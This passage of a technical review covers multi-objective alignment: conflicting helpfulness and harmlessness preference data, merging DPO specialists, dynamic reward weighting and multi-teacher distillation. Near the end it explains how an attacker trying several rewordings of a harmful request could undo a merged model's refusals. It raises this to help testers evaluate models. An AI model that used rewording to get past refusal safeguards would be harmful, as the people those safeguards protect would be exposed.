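Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, varied the amount of conflict in their preference data. Each prompt has two replies, and a separate label for each value marks the better one. A pair conflicts if the labels mark different replies. In BeaverTails, a dataset labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, 53.8% of the pairs conflict.

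The researchers built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. From each set they trained one DPO specialist per value and averaged the specialists' weights with several coefficients. As the share of conflict rose, the merged models got worse on both values across the whole range of coefficients. At 90%, they were close to the model before preference training. The pattern was the same with Llama 2, a stronger base model.

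Merging was not the only cause. MODPO, which combines the values during training instead of averaging weights, also got worse as conflict increased. A short calculation shows why. For one conflicting pair, let $z$ be DPO's penalty strength times how much more the model favours the first reply, in log-probability, than the reference does. With importance $p$ on the value that prefers the first reply, the joint DPO loss is

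$$-p\log\sigma(z)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-z),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is smallest at $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the values are equally important, that is zero, so even perfect joint training keeps the reference model's preference between the two replies. Averaging gives a similar result, because the two specialists learn opposite lessons from the same pair and their changes roughly cancel.

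A merged model that stays near its starting point may therefore be the correct compromise for the data. But the data contain only two replies, and neither is good on both values, so training never rewards a careful answer like the one that states the dosing limits.

Li and colleagues fill this gap by generating better replies. They combine the specialists' output probabilities to write new replies, then have the combined model criticise and revise them. They keep a new reply only if it scores higher than both original replies on both values, according to the specialists' implied rewards. They then train the specialists with the new reply as the preferred one, which removes the conflict because the same reply is now better on both values. On BeaverTails, the average improvement was 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness on the reward models' scales. The extra training also improved the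 models made by averaging the specialists' weights.

On BeaverTails, the new replies were much more harmless than the best original replies but still slightly less helpful, according to the reward models used for testing. Simply removing conflicting pairs also has a drawback. Specialists trained on less conflicting data were more alike, so changing the merging coefficients gave a narrower choice of trade-offs.

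### Joint training with changing weights

A developer who trains one model on all the rewards can also adjust the reward weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weights miss some good compromises. Suppose one model scores 1 on the first of two values and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. The third is Pareto-optimal among them, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, its total is always 0.45, while one of the others always gets at least 0.5.

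That argument is weaker than it looks when applied to average scores. Choosing between the first two models by coin toss would give an average of 0.5 on each value, which is higher than the third model's score on both. The reason to prefer the third model is its consistency, which average scores don't measure.

One of their two methods gives more weight to rewards that still have a lot to teach the model. At each step it multiplies the weight on reward $i$ by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $\mu$ limits the change, and

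$$I_i=g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of reward $i$. A reward gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it would also improve the others.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. With the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, adaptive weights on these three goals gave 83.6% accuracy, an average of 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.98. The fixed weights that gave the highest accuracy were equally accurate, but their answers averaged 831 tokens and scored 0.95 for clarity. Brevity was easy to learn, so its adaptive weight soon fell to about 0.2 and most of the rest went to accuracy. With another algorithm, RLOO, adaptive weights gave shorter and clearer answers than fixed weights, but not the highest accuracy.

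These goals can mostly improve together. For two rewards, the difference $I_1-I_2$ equals $\|g_1\|^2-\|g_2\|^2$, so the rule shifts weight towards the reward with the longer gradient. If a developer wants helpfulness to count for 0.8 and harmlessness for 0.2, the harmlessness gradient at the joint optimum is four times as long as the helpfulness gradient. The rule would move weight to harmlessness and away from the intended balance. It is better suited to goals that differ in difficulty than to values whose importance someone has already decided.

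Lu and colleagues report limited gains when goals really conflict. In two other models, shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy, and adaptive weights couldn't avoid the trade-off. They compared their method with fixed weights and another gradient-based method, but not with merged specialists, so the experiments don't show whether their method or merging handles conflicting values better.

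### What developers do with their specialists

Developers use averaging in production. *Command A* (2025), the technical report for a language model aimed at businesses, describes an ordinary weighted average of expert models from different domains. The developers chose the weights by manual search. Giving an expert more weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses in other domains were "much less predictable". They also tried spherical interpolation and task vectors, which complicated the process without significantly improving performance.

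Four technical reports from 2026 describe distillation instead. The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from several specialists while writing its own answers:

1. Developers train the specialists separately.
2. The student writes a reply to a prompt.
3. The specialist for that prompt's domain calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens.
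4. Training makes the student's probabilities more like that specialist's.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the loss as

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the next token in the student's own reply and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. This is the KL divergence of the student from the specialist. The MiMo developers can also add a reward for the outcome of the whole reply, while those behind *Motif 3* (2026) left such rewards out and trained their student only on the probabilities from seven specialists.

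*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers rejected the simpler method of copying the specialists' finished answers because a student trained only on those answers gets no guidance when its own mistakes lead it somewhere the specialists would never have gone. Their method was demanding to run because it used twelve specialists with 250 billion weights each, too many to keep on the accelerators together, so the system had to swap them in from ordinary memory as needed. Averaging twelve sets of weights would require no training.

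The choice of specialist by domain also avoids much of the problem that averaging has to solve. A mathematics prompt goes to the mathematics specialist, and the programming specialist has no influence on it. Helpfulness and harmlessness can't be divided in that way, because both apply to a borderline request. Suppose that a developer instead picked specialist $i$ at random with probability $p_i$ for every prompt. For complete replies, the student's average loss would be

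$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)=\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi\,\Big\|\,\tfrac1Z\prod_i\pi_i^{p_i}\Big)-\log Z .$$

The best student is therefore the normalised product of the specialists' probabilities. Distillation could in principle put that compromise into a single model, as Hamidieh and colleagues suggested, but the student would reproduce any errors in the specialists' probabilities.

None of the four reports describes such a compromise between separate specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest. It describes two experts, one trained for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determined which expert was used as the teacher. The same expert covered both helpfulness and safety, the two values most likely to conflict.

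Merging can also provide a starting point for distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merged five specialists in weight space to create a student, which then learned from the same five. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) used a similar method with six specialists for tasks involving text and images, training the merged student on questions that a specialist could answer but the student couldn't. The student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the strongest earlier method. That improvement came from the whole training procedure, so it doesn't measure how much the merged start contributed.

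Both studies begin by averaging specialists, so the specialists must share a starting model. But the average doesn't have to perform as well as a rewarded soup. It only has to be a good place to resume training, which can then correct its mistakes.

### Consistency across rewordings

A merged model could do well on all these tests and still give opposite answers to two versions of the same question. Yang, Choudhary, Hammoud, Thakkar, Li and their colleagues do not report testing their merged models on reworded questions, or checking whether the models' answers to related questions are consistent.

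The published averages reveal little about how consistently a merged model treats different wordings of the same request. The plain average of the grader and the refuser refused about 81% of attacks. If a model with that refusal rate were given 100 harmful requests, each written in five ways, it would accept 95 of the 500 versions. It might accept all five versions of 19 requests and be perfectly consistent, or it might accept one version each of 95 requests, so that rewording could undo nearly every refusal. An attacker who can try several wordings would find the model far easier to exploit in the second case.

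Merging may make a model's choice between answering and refusing more sensitive to wording. Take the log-probability of answering a borderline request minus the log-probability of refusing it. Suppose that, depending on the wording, this difference is between 8 and 12 for the helpfulness specialist and between −12 and −8 for the harmlessness specialist. The first then consistently favors answering, and the second consistently favors refusing. If averaging weights approximates averaging these differences, the merged model's difference lies between −2 and 2, and small changes in wording determine whether it helps.

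Joint training can face the same near-tie if the rewards balance. However, a jointly trained model would produce both kinds of reply during training, so it could learn from their rewards which small effects matter. The specialists can't learn this because they almost never produce the reply their training disfavours. This argument rests on the approximation, not on experimental results. A third reply, such as a careful partial answer, could also win for every wording and remove the inconsistency.

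Uppaal and colleagues' sets of rewordings would suit the comparison with joint training proposed earlier. The merged and jointly trained models would need to match on average helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model would also need to answer each wording several times, because randomly sampled replies to the same wording can conflict.

Testers should separately check whether a merged model answers related questions consistently. If it refuses to approve a second 500 mg dose of paracetamol, it should also refuse 1,000 mg for the same person at the same time. If nothing else changes, it should not give stricter advice to someone who has waited longer since the first dose. These requests can be correctly ranked by how much caution they need, even when people disagree about which to approve, so testers can use them to detect an incoherent policy without first deciding how to weigh helpfulness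 against harmlessness.
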